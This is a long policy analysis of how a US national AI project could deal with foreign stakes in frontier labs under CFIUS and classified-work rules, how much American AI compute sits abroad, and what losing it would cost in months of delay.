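A national project would be most likely to trigger a CFIUS review if it created a new company in which foreign investors gained rights they did not have before. Suppose the labs contribute their businesses, SoftBank and MGX contribute money, and each investor gets a director. The board seats would make both investments reviewable, however small the stakes. If an investor could also veto the budget or the choice of chief executive, CFIUS could treat the arrangement as foreign control. Registering the company outside the United States wouldn't avoid review, because the regulation's test is whether someone is contributing an American business.

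Classified work would add another restriction. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on purchase of United States defense contractors* bars companies controlled by foreign governments from taking over certain contractors, including those that need access to the most secret information. But it exempts deals that the government has not suspended or prohibited through the CFIUS process, and a minority stake for MGX would probably not be a takeover anyway.

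A review of the project company would be unusual because the committee would be examining a deal that the president had arranged. Agencies could still disagree, for example if the Defense Department objected to a Gulf director while the Commerce Department wanted the money. This could delay the project by a few months, but the president would make the final decision.

TikTok's new American joint venture shows how flexible an administration can be when it wants a deal. TikTok's American business moved to the venture in January 2026, and MGX owns 15% of it and has a board seat. The venture handles data on a very large number of Americans, yet the administration accepted a Gulf state investor as part of the solution to a security problem with China. A president who needed Abu Dhabi's money for a national project could probably find a similar compromise.

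### Can the government reopen a cleared stake?

Once CFIUS tells the parties in writing that it has finished with a deal, the investor is generally safe from further review. The government can reopen the case only if someone gave the committee false or incomplete information that mattered, or if a party seriously broke a security agreement and no other remedy would be adequate. A new president, a crisis with China, or a new plan for the lab is not enough to reopen it.

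A stake that CFIUS has never cleared has no such protection. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 31.800.701 Finality of actions under section 721* lets the president act years later against a deal since 1988 that gave a foreign investor control, or against a smaller reviewable stake acquired since February 2020. ByteDance bought the app Musical.ly in 2017 without clearance and merged it into TikTok. In August 2020, Trump ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's American business.

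A short declaration doesn't always protect a deal from later review. CFIUS may respond that it can't reach a conclusion from the declaration alone. The parties can then complete the deal, but the government can still review it. An investor with a large stake therefore has a good reason to file a full notice even when the rules don't require one.

Clearance covers only the rights that CFIUS reviewed. After clearing a 4% stake with access to technical information, CFIUS could review the investor's later purchase of another 5% if it came with a board seat, but not if it came with no new rights. Once CFIUS has allowed an investor to take direct control, the investor can usually buy the rest of the company without another review.

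If SoftBank has never received clearance for its OpenAI shares, a president could threaten to force a sale, but only if SoftBank ever had rights that CFIUS can review. CFIUS has no jurisdiction if the shares are purely passive, even though they are worth about $100 billion. This makes the investors with the least influence over the labs the hardest for CFIUS to remove.

### How CFIUS could help the project

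When a foreign investor needs the president's approval for a deal, the president could demand something for the government in return. The best example is the golden share in U.S. Steel, which gave the government lasting rights in the company as a condition of its sale to a Japanese buyer. If a sovereign fund wanted a board seat at a lab, the president could ask for similar rights over the lab's data centers before agreeing.

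Such a condition might go beyond what the law allows, because conditions are supposed to address the risk from the foreign investment. A limit on the fund's access to model weights clearly does that, but a promise to lend the lab's compute to the government is much harder to justify that way. But if the lab, the investor and the president all agreed to the bargain, none of them would have much reason to challenge it in court.

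The America First Investment Policy also criticizes open-ended security agreements and favors specific steps that companies can complete by a deadline. But four months later the president accepted the golden share, which has no obvious end date, so the policy is unlikely to stop him if he wants a permanent say in a lab's decisions.

A forced sale could remove an investor that threatened to leak technical information or obstruct the project, but the government would then need a buyer for the shares. Selling a stake as large as SoftBank's could also hurt the lab just when the project depended on it. Suspending SoftBank's special rights, if it has any, would solve most security problems with much less disruption.

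CFIUS can't give the president a general power to force foreign investors out of the labs. To act against passive shareholders, he would have to use another law, such as the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets him freeze foreign-owned property in a declared emergency but not normally take ownership of it. He may not need to do either, since a shareholder with no access and few votes is not much of an obstacle.

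### Foreign owners and classified work

A national project would probably involve classified information, which a company can handle only if it has a facility clearance. The company must report signs of foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The government then considers whether a foreign owner could gain access to secrets or interfere with the work.

The reporting form covers foreign ownership of 5% or more of any class of the company's shares, as well as foreign directors, debts, contracts and income. Crossing the 5% threshold starts an assessment but does not disqualify the company. The assessment also covers the investor's country, the investor's ties to that country's government, and the sensitivity of the work. The usual remedies become stricter as the investor's power increases.

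| Investor's position | Usual remedy | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Too few votes to elect a director, and no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board bars the investor from classified information and confirms this every year |
| A right to a board seat, but no control | Security control agreement | Cleared American outside directors join the board and oversee security |
| Control, with a continuing role in the business | Special security agreement | Stricter oversight, and often a separate government finding before the company can see the most secret information |
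| Control, with almost no continuing role | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared Americans exercise the owner's votes, and in a voting trust they also hold legal title to the shares |

SoftBank's 13% stake in OpenAI is well above the reporting threshold. If SoftBank has no right to a board seat and can't elect a director with its own votes, a board resolution would normally be enough. OpenAI's directors would acknowledge the stake, formally exclude SoftBank from classified information and certify each year that the exclusion was working. SoftBank could keep its shares, votes and profits.

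If SoftBank had a board seat, OpenAI would need a security control agreement. SoftBank's director could still take part in ordinary business, but cleared outside directors would handle classified matters without him. A proxy agreement or voting trust would be excessive for a 13% holder unless SoftBank had some other way to control OpenAI, such as broad veto rights.

SoftBank's other dealings with OpenAI could complicate the assessment, because officials also look at contracts and debts. If its subsidiary SB Energy became one of OpenAI's main landlords, SoftBank would have some influence over the lab beyond what its shares provide. The government might then want additional safeguards, such as a guarantee that OpenAI could stay in a building during a dispute.

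Foreign minority stakes have not kept the labs out of defense work so far. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. This suggests that the Pentagon regards these shareholders as a manageable risk. It doesn't prove that each lab has its own facility clearance, since a lab can sometimes supply its models through a contractor that already has one.

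The FOCI rules would be a greater burden for foreign-controlled data center companies. SB Energy and Core42 would need one of the stricter remedies if their own staff had to handle classified information. Negotiating a proxy agreement and clearing the people who would run it can take many months. The government could avoid some of that delay by putting classified work in American-owned data centers and using the foreign-owned ones for the labs' ordinary customers.

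## How much American frontier compute lies outside US reach?

About 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves about 18% in other countries, and American companies own a large but uncertain part of it. The five largest American hyperscalers probably have between a tenth and a fifth of their AI compute abroad, and are very unlikely to have much more than a quarter there. The labs may have a smaller share abroad, but none publishes where all its chips are.

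The share of American frontier compute outside US reach depends on which total is used. In January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents of AI compute, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The five hyperscalers owned about 10.7 million of that, and the five leading labs were using about 6.1 million, much of it rented from the hyperscalers. World compute is the right total for comparing the United States with China. A president who wants to give orders to the hyperscalers needs to know how much compute they own abroad, while one who only wants to take over the labs' contracts needs to know where the chips the labs use are located.

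Not all of the compute abroad is outside US reach, since some of it has American owners.

### Where the chips went

Epoch AI's 72% comes mainly from customs records, plus production data for the chips China makes itself. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step in which a factory mounts and connects the finished silicon. 何映辰 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, explains that Epoch AI used this to trace where the chips went next. The method's great advantage over searching for data centers is that it counts chips in buildings nobody has found.

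The American share seems to be growing. 何映辰 reports that the United States received 78% of the new AI compute in the first half of 2026. A country's share also depends on whether we count chips or computing power. China has almost a fifth of the world's AI chips but only about a tenth of the computing power, because its chips are slower on average, partly due to export controls.

Customs officers record where a shipment is going, but not who will own or use it. A chip that Microsoft installs in London and one that the British government installs there look the same in trade data. Shipments can also be re-exported without a proper record. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz considers this gap consistent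 with large-scale smuggling.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 4% of the world total and the high estimate about 11%. If the customs figures count some of those chips in the countries they passed through, China has more than 10% of the world's compute and the other countries have less than 18%. The American share would change less, unless the smugglers bought many of the chips in the United States.

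An older estimate made with a different method gives a similar American share. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which is based on a list of known computing clusters, puts the United States at about 75% of performance and China at 15%. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also put the American share at about 75% in 2025, and the European Union's at less than 5%. A large error in the American share is therefore unlikely. But nearly all the compute in question here falls in the small share left for countries other than the United States and China, and estimates of that share differ by almost a factor of two, from 10% on the older figures to 18% on the newer ones.

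### What the hyperscalers own

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google has roughly a quarter of the world total. The full American share is higher because the 71% excludes SpaceX, CoreWeave and many smaller owners.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides chip makers' reported sales among buyers, using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. It counts a chip when its maker records the revenue. The first buyer is often a company that assembles servers, so weeks or months can pass before the chip is working in a data center. Some chips have several owners. Meta's Hyperion data center, for example, will partly belong to outside investors.

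The ownership data do not include location, but Epoch AI notes that American hyperscalers fairly commonly build abroad. Some of their chips are in Ireland or Japan, and some of the chips in the United States belong to other companies. It is therefore a coincidence that the share of compute the hyperscalers own (71%) is so close to the share in the United States (72%).

### What the labs use

Epoch AI estimates how much compute each of the five labs was using in December 2025, whoever owned it.

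| Lab | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta's AI lab | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or two-fifths of world AI compute. The estimates are based on the labs' disclosures about electrical power where available, and otherwise on financial filings, analysts' figures and studies of large data centers. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies don't reveal how they divide their chips between the labs and other work. SpaceXAI has the narrowest range.

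These figures include research, training and inference, but again do not show where the computing takes place. The total would be the same whether an American customer's ChatGPT question and a German customer's ran in the same building in Iowa or on different continents.

### Counting sites and megawatts

Epoch AI has added up the capacity of 99 data center sites, which have a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 gigawatts with cooling and other overhead. The five largest have about 4.9 million H100 equivalents between them, equal to nearly a third of the world's total in January 2026.

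Epoch AI finds most sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. It estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment, for example by counting the fans on the roof, and then infers how many chips the site could supply. The power estimates are accurate enough for comparing large sites, since Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports that about 80% of them should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

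The list is much less reliable as a guide to national shares, and a foreign share calculated from it would mean little. Epoch AI estimates that the list covers 46% of the AI compute in operation, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, where building permits are easier to find online. To compensate, the researchers accept smaller sites abroad than in the United States. They still miss many data centers below 100 megawatts, and several of the foreign sites that American companies use or have planned to use are that small.

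The list is better for setting a minimum, because the sites on it certainly exist. But a site with an unknown user, such as Nusajaya, cannot safely be counted in the American total.

Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, tracks hyperscale data centers, a much broader category. Its *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* puts 54% of the world's hyperscale capacity, measured in megawatts of IT load, in the United States at the end of 2024. Europe and China each had roughly 15%. The American share was 55% by the third quarter of 2025, up from 52% three years earlier, according to Synergy's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025).

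These shares are far below Epoch AI's 72% because Synergy tracks 21 large internet companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and counts the servers that run their shops, social networks and email as well as their AI chips. Companies built many of those older data centers near their customers around the world. A megawatt of ordinary servers counts as much as a megawatt of the newest Nvidia chips. Synergy's figures therefore almost certainly understate the American share of AI compute, but they show where the hyperscalers already have buildings and power connections that could support AI chips later.

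Most of the largest hyperscale data center markets are American, and the concentration is increasing. Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026) lists 15 American markets among the top 20, which together have 60% of the world's hyperscale capacity. Tokyo and Sydney dropped out of the top 20 in the past year, and Dublin is the only European market left. Capacity in Texas grew by 71% in a year, about twice the world average, although Johor and Jakarta are also growing quickly.

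Plans for future sites are less concentrated. Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) counts almost 1,500 large data centers in the worldwide pipeline, almost half of them in the United States. The count gives a small site in Jakarta the same weight as a gigawatt campus in Texas, so it doesn't mean that the American share of computing power is about to fall to half. The American projects alone would add about 45 gigawatts.

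### Alphabet's accounts

Annual reports partly make up for the missing locations, because companies disclose where their fixed assets are. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had $66.5 billion of its $261.8 billion in long-lived assets outside the United States at the end of 2025, according to its *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas* (2026). That is 25%, almost the same share as a year earlier. Of the $77 billion it added during 2025, 27% was abroad.

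Auditors check these numbers, which makes them more trustworthy than most estimates of AI compute, but they are much less specific. The total includes offices, leased buildings, network equipment and ordinary servers as well as AI chips. It is also a book value after depreciation, so a ten-year-old data center in Belgium may count for little even if it is serving many new customers, while land stays at its full purchase price.

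Probably less than a quarter of Google's AI chips are abroad. The company had foreign offices and data centers long before it began buying AI hardware on the present scale, and its largest known AI projects are mostly in the United States. But the 27% figure for 2025 is a reason for caution, because Alphabet did not shift its investment toward the United States during a year of enormous spending on AI.

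### How much could Washington claim?

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure American reach directly. They searched 193 countries for data center projects and found 775 in 123 countries, all outside the United States. They recorded who would operate each project and, where possible, how much it would cost. They used cost as a rough substitute for computing power, which few projects disclose.

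American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the $360 billion total value. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the American share was 27% by number and 56% by value. Chinese companies operated projects worth 5% of the total value, mostly inside China, though the researchers warn that public information on Chinese projects is poor.

They then added this to Synergy's estimate that 54% of the world's capacity is on American soil. The other 46% is abroad, and American companies operate 48% of that:

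0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

By this estimate, the United States could have a legal claim to about 76% of the world's computing capacity because of where it is or who operates it. The 56% figure for AI projects gives an estimate of 80%.

The 54% covers hyperscale data centers of all kinds, so Epoch AI's 72% is a better starting point for AI. The same calculation gives 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.48, or about 85%. But 10 of the 28 percentage points outside the United States are in China, where an American order would be very unlikely to work. If all the compute in China counts as unreachable, the 48% share applies only to the other 18 points, and the total is 0.72 + 0.18 × 0.48, or about 81%.

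The largest gap in the data is that 36% of the investment abroad had no known operator. If American companies run all of it, they would have 84% of the value abroad, and their share of the world total would rise from 81% to 87%. If they run about three-quarters of it, as they do of the projects with known operators, their share of the world total would be between 85% and 86%. The American share of compute abroad is therefore quite uncertain, but this changes the American share of the world total by only a few points because most of that total is on American soil.

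Richardson and colleagues' dataset also ends in the third quarter of 2024, before anyone had announced Stargate UAE or Humain's chip purchases. At Epoch AI's estimate of about $38 billion, Stargate UAE alone would add a tenth to the dataset's total value. It would reduce the American share from 48% to 43% if G42 counts as the operator, or raise it to 53% if OpenAI and Oracle do. The total includes both existing and planned data centers, and some of the planned ones may never be built.

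These totals show how much computing the United States might assert some legal claim over, not how much it could command. Richardson and colleagues expect that it would have to negotiate with host governments to use those claims. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) finds a similar gap across the whole AI supply chain between the positions linked to a country's companies and those linked to its territory. It links Swiss companies to nine positions but Swiss territory to only one, and Vietnamese companies to one position but Vietnamese territory to four. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither a company's home nor a site's location is enough to establish government control.

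### An upper bound for the hyperscalers

Together, the customs and ownership figures put bounds on how much American compute is abroad. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute. The five hyperscalers own 71 of them, and 18 units are in countries other than the United States and China. If the hyperscalers owned all 18, about 25% of their compute (18/71) would be in those countries, which is the maximum. The minimum is zero, since the 72 units in the United States could include all 71.

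This assumes that the hyperscalers have no AI compute in China. They may have a little, but American export rules and Chinese restrictions on foreign cloud companies make a large amount unlikely. If China's 10 units could also belong to the hyperscalers, the limit would be 39%, which is implausible.

The dates are a more serious problem, because Epoch AI's ownership figure is for the end of 2025, while the customs figures seem to run to the middle of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year. If the total stock grew at the same rate, more than a third of the mid-2026 total was added after the end of 2025. If the United States received 78% of that newer compute, it had only about 68% or 69% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. With China still at 10%, the limit for the hyperscalers rises from 25%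 to about 30%.

The older estimates give a lower limit. If the United States had 75% of the world's compute and China 15%, only 10% would be left for other countries, and the limit would be 14%. A quarter is therefore a reasonable bound, but not a strict one.

The actual share must be lower, because some of the 18 units belong to other owners, including European governments with their own supercomputers, Gulf companies, and smaller cloud companies such as Nscale and CoreWeave. Alphabet reports that 25% of its fixed assets are abroad. If all five hyperscalers had that share of their AI compute abroad, they would own about 18 units there, which is everything outside the United States and China. That is too many, given the other owners, so either the other four keep a larger share of their chips in the United States, or Alphabet's AI chips are more concentrated there than its other property.

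The operator data allow a better guess. If American companies run between 48% and 75% of the compute in these other countries, they run about 9 to 13 of the 18 units. If nearly all of this belongs to the five hyperscalers, it would be 12% to 19% of the compute they own. In January 2026 that was between 1.3 and 2 million H100e, about as much as OpenAI was using in total.

### OpenAI in early 2028

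The hyperscalers' foreign compute is spread over many countries, but OpenAI could soon have a large amount in one place abroad. OpenAI is the only lab that has disclosed its power capacity over several years. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

If OpenAI's capacity keeps tripling every year, it will reach about 17 gigawatts at the beginning of 2028. The full gigawatt of Stargate UAE would then be about 6% of the total. If it only doubles each year, OpenAI will have 7.6 gigawatts, and Stargate UAE would be 13%.

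OpenAI would find it difficult to triple its power capacity twice more. The computing power of new chips is growing about 2.5 times a year worldwide, and the electrical power they use must be growing more slowly because each generation does more work per watt. OpenAI could therefore triple its power only by taking a growing share of the world's new chips. But it planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, so one more tripling is plausible. If its capacity triples in 2026 and doubles in 2027, Stargate UAE would be about 9% of the total.

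These percentages may compare two different measures of power. Epoch AI's cost estimate for Stargate UAE matches its usual $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so that site's one gigawatt probably excludes cooling, while OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts might include it. Unless it has better information about a site, Epoch AI assumes the whole facility needs up to 1.4 times as much power as the computers alone. If OpenAI's figure includes that much overhead, the Emirati share would be 8% with yearly tripling and 18% with yearly doubling.

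Calculating in computing power avoids this problem and gives similar results. The 2 million H100e planned for Stargate UAE are more than OpenAI was using worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If it quadruples twice more, the site would be 7% of OpenAI's total at the beginning of 2028. If it grows only as fast as worldwide chip sales, the site would be 18%.

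All of this assumes that the site is complete by then, which now looks optimistic, and that OpenAI uses all of it. If only the first 200 megawatts were in service, the site would account for 1% to 3% of OpenAI's power. OpenAI's other foreign plans are smaller for now. The first 100 megawatts in India and the first stage at Narvik would add another 1 to 3 percentage points if OpenAI used all of both. But if the Indian site grew to its full gigawatt, it would matter as much as the Abu Dhabi site.

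### Differences between the labs

SpaceXAI has no known large site abroad. Anthropic's compute also seems to be mostly in the United States. Project Rainier in Indiana provided about 42% of the compute the company was using at the end of 2025, and Anthropic has since rented Colossus 1. The rest comes mainly from Amazon and Google, which could be running some of it in other countries.

Google DeepMind and Meta's lab use their parent companies' data centers, so the share of their compute that is abroad depends on decisions that neither parent discloses. Google has more reason than Meta to put AI chips abroad, because it also has cloud customers there. But a chip in a Google data center in Finland may run a Finnish bank's workloads and never DeepMind's.

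OpenAI has the largest plans for overseas data centers. In 2025 it used about half of its compute for research and training and half for inference. At that split, if it keeps all research and training in the United States, having 20% of its total compute abroad would mean running 40% of its inference there. That is possible, since most of its users are outside the United States, but it is probably more than OpenAI runs abroad now.

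The table gives rough ranges. For most of the labs, the upper figure for American-owned compute abroad applies if their chips are spread as widely as the hyperscalers' own, and the lower figure applies if all their rented compute is in the United States. Google DeepMind's upper figure comes from Alphabet's accounts. The first row uses data on operators as a proxy for owners, though the two are not always the same companies.

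| Compute counted | On US soil | US-owned abroad | Foreign-owned abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI compute | About 72% | 9–15% | 13–19%, including about 10% in China |
| Owned by the five hyperscalers | 81–88% | 12–19% | None, by definition |
| Used by OpenAI, late 2026 | 80–100% | 0–20% | Close to zero |
| Used by OpenAI, early 2028, if Stargate UAE is complete | 62–94% | 0–20% | 6–18% |
| Used by Anthropic | 80–100%, probably near the top | 0–20% | None known |
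| Used by Google DeepMind | 75–100% | 0–25% | None known |
| Used by Meta's AI lab | 80–100% | 0–20% | None known |
| Used by SpaceXAI | Close to 100% | Close to zero | None known |

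## Could a national project do without the compute it cannot reach?

Between a tenth and a fifth of the compute that American companies own is probably abroad. Losing all of it would set a national project back by about one and a half to three months, as long as the supply of new chips keeps growing at its recent rate. A project trying to win a race could accept that delay, but one trying to halt all other frontier work would fail if even one large site remained outside its control.

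### The gap in months

Suppose American companies have 100 units of compute and the project can't use 10 or 20 of them. The delay is the time the remaining 90 or 80 units need to grow to 100. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. If the total stock grows at the same rate and the missing share stays constant, the delay in months is:

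12 × ln(1 / (1 − missing share)) / ln(yearly growth factor)

This gives 1.4 months for a missing tenth and 2.9 months for a missing fifth. The result depends heavily on the growth rate.

| Yearly growth in compute | Delay if a tenth is missing | Delay if a fifth is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.2 months | 2.4 months |
| 2.5 times | 1.4 months | 2.9 months |
| 2 times | 1.8 months | 3.9 months |
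| 1.5 times | 3.1 months | 6.6 months |
| None | Permanent | Permanent |

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Growth has shown some signs of slowing since then, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

The delay is small compared with the time a merger would save. At the end of 2025, the five labs together were using about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI. If its compute grew 2.5-fold a year, OpenAI would need more than 16 months to reach that level by itself. Even without a fifth of the combined compute, the merger would still save more than 13 months of growth.

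The government could also fill the gap from other compute at home. A fifth of what the labs were using is about 1.2 million H100e. The five hyperscalers probably had at least 8.6 million in the United States, more than all the labs were using, and much of it was running advertising systems or serving cloud customers. Taking it would hurt those businesses, and there may be less to take later because the labs may already be using more of it. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of world compute, grow a third faster than the total, and have about 80% within five years.

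Losing foreign sites would not reduce the size of the largest American clusters, which matter most for big training runs. The computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, the largest will have about 9 million H100 equivalents by mid-2028, more than four times the planned capacity of Stargate UAE.

The calculation no longer holds if new chips stop arriving. A Chinese attack on Taiwan could prompt the government to start a national project and also cut off most of its chip supply. The project would then be unable to replace a missing fifth of its compute, and any work that needed the whole pool would take 25% longer. Obtaining the chips already abroad would then be worth much more effort.

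### Leave the foreign machines to serve users

The easiest adaptation is to do research and training at home and let the foreign sites run finished models for customers. OpenAI does enough inference that it could have a fifth of its compute abroad without taking any away from research. If a data center in Norway takes over customer queries that one in Iowa used to handle, the machines in Iowa are free for the project. The project benefits even if it can't control the foreign site, as long as the site keeps serving customers.

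Some work can't move abroad, such as services for hospitals or government agencies that must keep their data in the United States. The exchange doesn't help a secret project that stops selling its models. It also requires the labs to keep copies of their models on foreign machines, which is one of the main risks of having compute abroad.

### Ship the chips back

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would give governments 120 days to consolidate all but the smallest chip clusters in declared facilities and require them to give 14 days' notice of any transfer. According to the commentary, officials would probably locate large data centers within days or weeks, but moving chips could take longer because the receiving sites might need more capacity first. Partly for this reason, the draft would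 leave large data centers where they are, under monitoring, and move only smaller clusters.

The two finished buildings of Stargate UAE have room for about 100,000 GB300 chips, or roughly 1,400 racks. A few dozen cargo flights could probably carry the racks. Installation could also be quick. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to get delivered hardware running, and by late that year it needed only weeks.

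Finding a building with 200 megawatts of spare power and the right cooling would be much harder. Building a new one typically takes about two years in the United States. Even the fast projects that Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe took about 16 months (the first phase of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas) and 18 months (nearly 500 megawatts at Project Rainier). If the pool grew at the recent rate for 16 months, chips equal to a tenth of it at the start would equal about 3% of it at the end.

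If a suitable building were empty, the project would usually do better to fill it with new chips, which do more computation per watt. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has called power the company's biggest problem. Old chips brought home would therefore often have to wait for a building with power. Shipping old chips home makes sense mainly if chips become scarcer than powered buildings, as they would if Taiwan stopped producing them.

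The owner and the host state would also have to agree to the move. A government willing to let the chips leave would probably also let the project use them where they are, which would be faster. The main exception is a site under threat of attack. Abu Dhabi, for example, might rather let the chips leave for a while than lose them to Iranian missiles.

### Build faster at home

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed in early 2025 that the government create "Special Compute Zones" for AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. One zone would match the capacity of the entire planned UAE–US campus. The government would choose places where companies could build quickly, such as federal land, existing nuclear sites and coal plants due to close. Owners planned to retire 74 coal plants, with a combined capacity of 35 gigawatts, by the end of 2029. The government would also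 speed up permits and help finance power plants. In return, the companies would have to protect their models against hackers working for foreign states.

IFP would also use the Defense Production Act to speed up permits and ease equipment shortages. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive on average, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest turbine manufacturers, is sold out through 2028. Phillips-Robins and colleagues are wary of using the act to decide which customers get scarce parts, because officials could easily misjudge such a fast-moving industry.

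A building program that began in a crisis would therefore add almost nothing in its first year. By the end of that year, ordinary growth would have made up for the missing compute several times over. But that growth depends on American sites getting power for their chips, so the best reason for a building program is to prevent a slowdown. If growth fell from 2.5 to 1.5 times a year, the missing fifth of its compute would delay the project by nearly four more months.

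Using the grid more flexibly is one promising way to find power quickly. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the European Union could accommodate about 110 gigawatts of new data centers if these cut their demand on the grid 1% of the time. A national project that mostly trained models at home would be well suited to this, since it is easier to pause a training run for an hour than to turn away millions of users.

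### Share the capacity with its hosts

The project could also try to bring in the host governments as partners. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, modeled on the program that developed the F-35 fighter. The allies would help pay for it and contribute chips, energy and researchers. The United States would probably make the final decisions, but the others could object or leave. After a successful pilot, the partnership could absorb the remaining national and private frontier projects, and chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to it.

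An agreement like this would solve most of the legal problems at a site such as Narvik, because the Norwegian government would be a partner in the project with a reason to help. It would help less with sites in the Gulf. Belfield has in mind liberal democracies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and members of the European Union, so Stargate UAE would need a separate agreement. Belfield also suggests putting the partnership's clusters in the United States for security, in which case the allies would mainly contribute money and expertise.

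Allies would have reason to ask for written guarantees. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but after the war the United States denied them access to the bomb. Belfield ranks an allied project above a private or purely national one for safety and legitimacy, but below both for feasibility.

Saving three months is a weak reason for a project to enter long negotiations. The stronger reason to share is that partners are less likely to start or support a rival.

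### Could the missing compute support a rival?

Compute that the project can't use is still available to someone else. A host state could take over a data center and train its own model there, and a sovereign fund could pay for more chips. MGX is already backing the planned French and Emirati data center.

According to Epoch AI, the largest training run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 calculations. If each H100e performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, about 40% of its peak at the usual precision, the first two buildings of Stargate UAE could repeat that run in about two months, and the full gigawatt could do it in a week.

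But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. If that trend holds, a frontier run at the beginning of 2028 will be more than 50 times as large as Grok 4's and would take the full gigawatt over 13 months. A host that seized the site would very probably finish well behind the project.

This estimate is somewhat too reassuring, because a rival could build on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI considers the best of these not too far behind in quality. Better training methods also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. A Gulf state with a gigawatt could probably have a very capable model of its own. But it would need new chips every year to stay near the frontier, and Washington could refuse to supply them.

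Allied governments could do more damage. Belfield points out that if the United States shut its allies out, they could combine Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap power from Canada, France and Scandinavia. They could also withhold machines and parts that the American project needed. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the best chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes essential equipment for producing them.

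But the allies would start a long way behind. Belfield cites a report that the European Commission was considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years. Per year, that is about 3% of the $670 billion that the biggest American technology companies will spend on compute in 2026, by Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figures. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also depend on American protection against China. Belfield thinks the allies would much rather join an American project than compete with it. If they did compete, they would be more likely to slow it down than to overtake it.

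An entire American lab is unlikely to move abroad and lead a rival effort. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the executive branch could easily use existing export controls to stop such a move, and probably would. Leicht adds in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that Anthropic would not want to give up the best capital market and its established supply of compute at a moment it considers decisive.

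Stopping individual researchers from leaving is much harder, and a national project might drive some of them away. Belfield expects that protecting the work against foreign intelligence services would mean intrusive vetting, travel restrictions, work in windowless secure rooms and perhaps a citizenship requirement. Belfield thinks these measures would severely hurt recruitment and retention. A foreign rival with money and a gigawatt of chips would be glad to hire the people who left. The project's own staffing rules could therefore strengthen a rival more than leaving some data centers out of the pool would.

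### Model weights and users abroad

The size of the missing share is a poor measure of the danger from stolen weights, because a thief needs only one copy of a model and can then run it for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. Brookings also warns that someone with covert access could manipulate the models. A host state with both the weights and a large data center could run many copies of a leading model and use them for its own AI research.

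The project can limit this risk by keeping its newest models at home and serving older or smaller ones abroad. It would have to do so before a dispute began, because it could not be sure of deleting every copy afterward. A stolen model would become less valuable as the project advanced, but it might still save a rival years of work. Bringing all the compute back to the United States would not by itself keep foreign spies out. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. That level is meant to stop organized criminals and disloyal employees.

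Serving users abroad is a strong reason to leave the foreign capacity alone. If the project took over the machines that serve Indian or European customers, it would lose their payments and annoy their governments to gain a few weeks of progress. At the revenue that Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume for a 100-megawatt site, a gigawatt of capacity would earn more than $20 billion a year. Losing that income would hurt a project that depended on private money.

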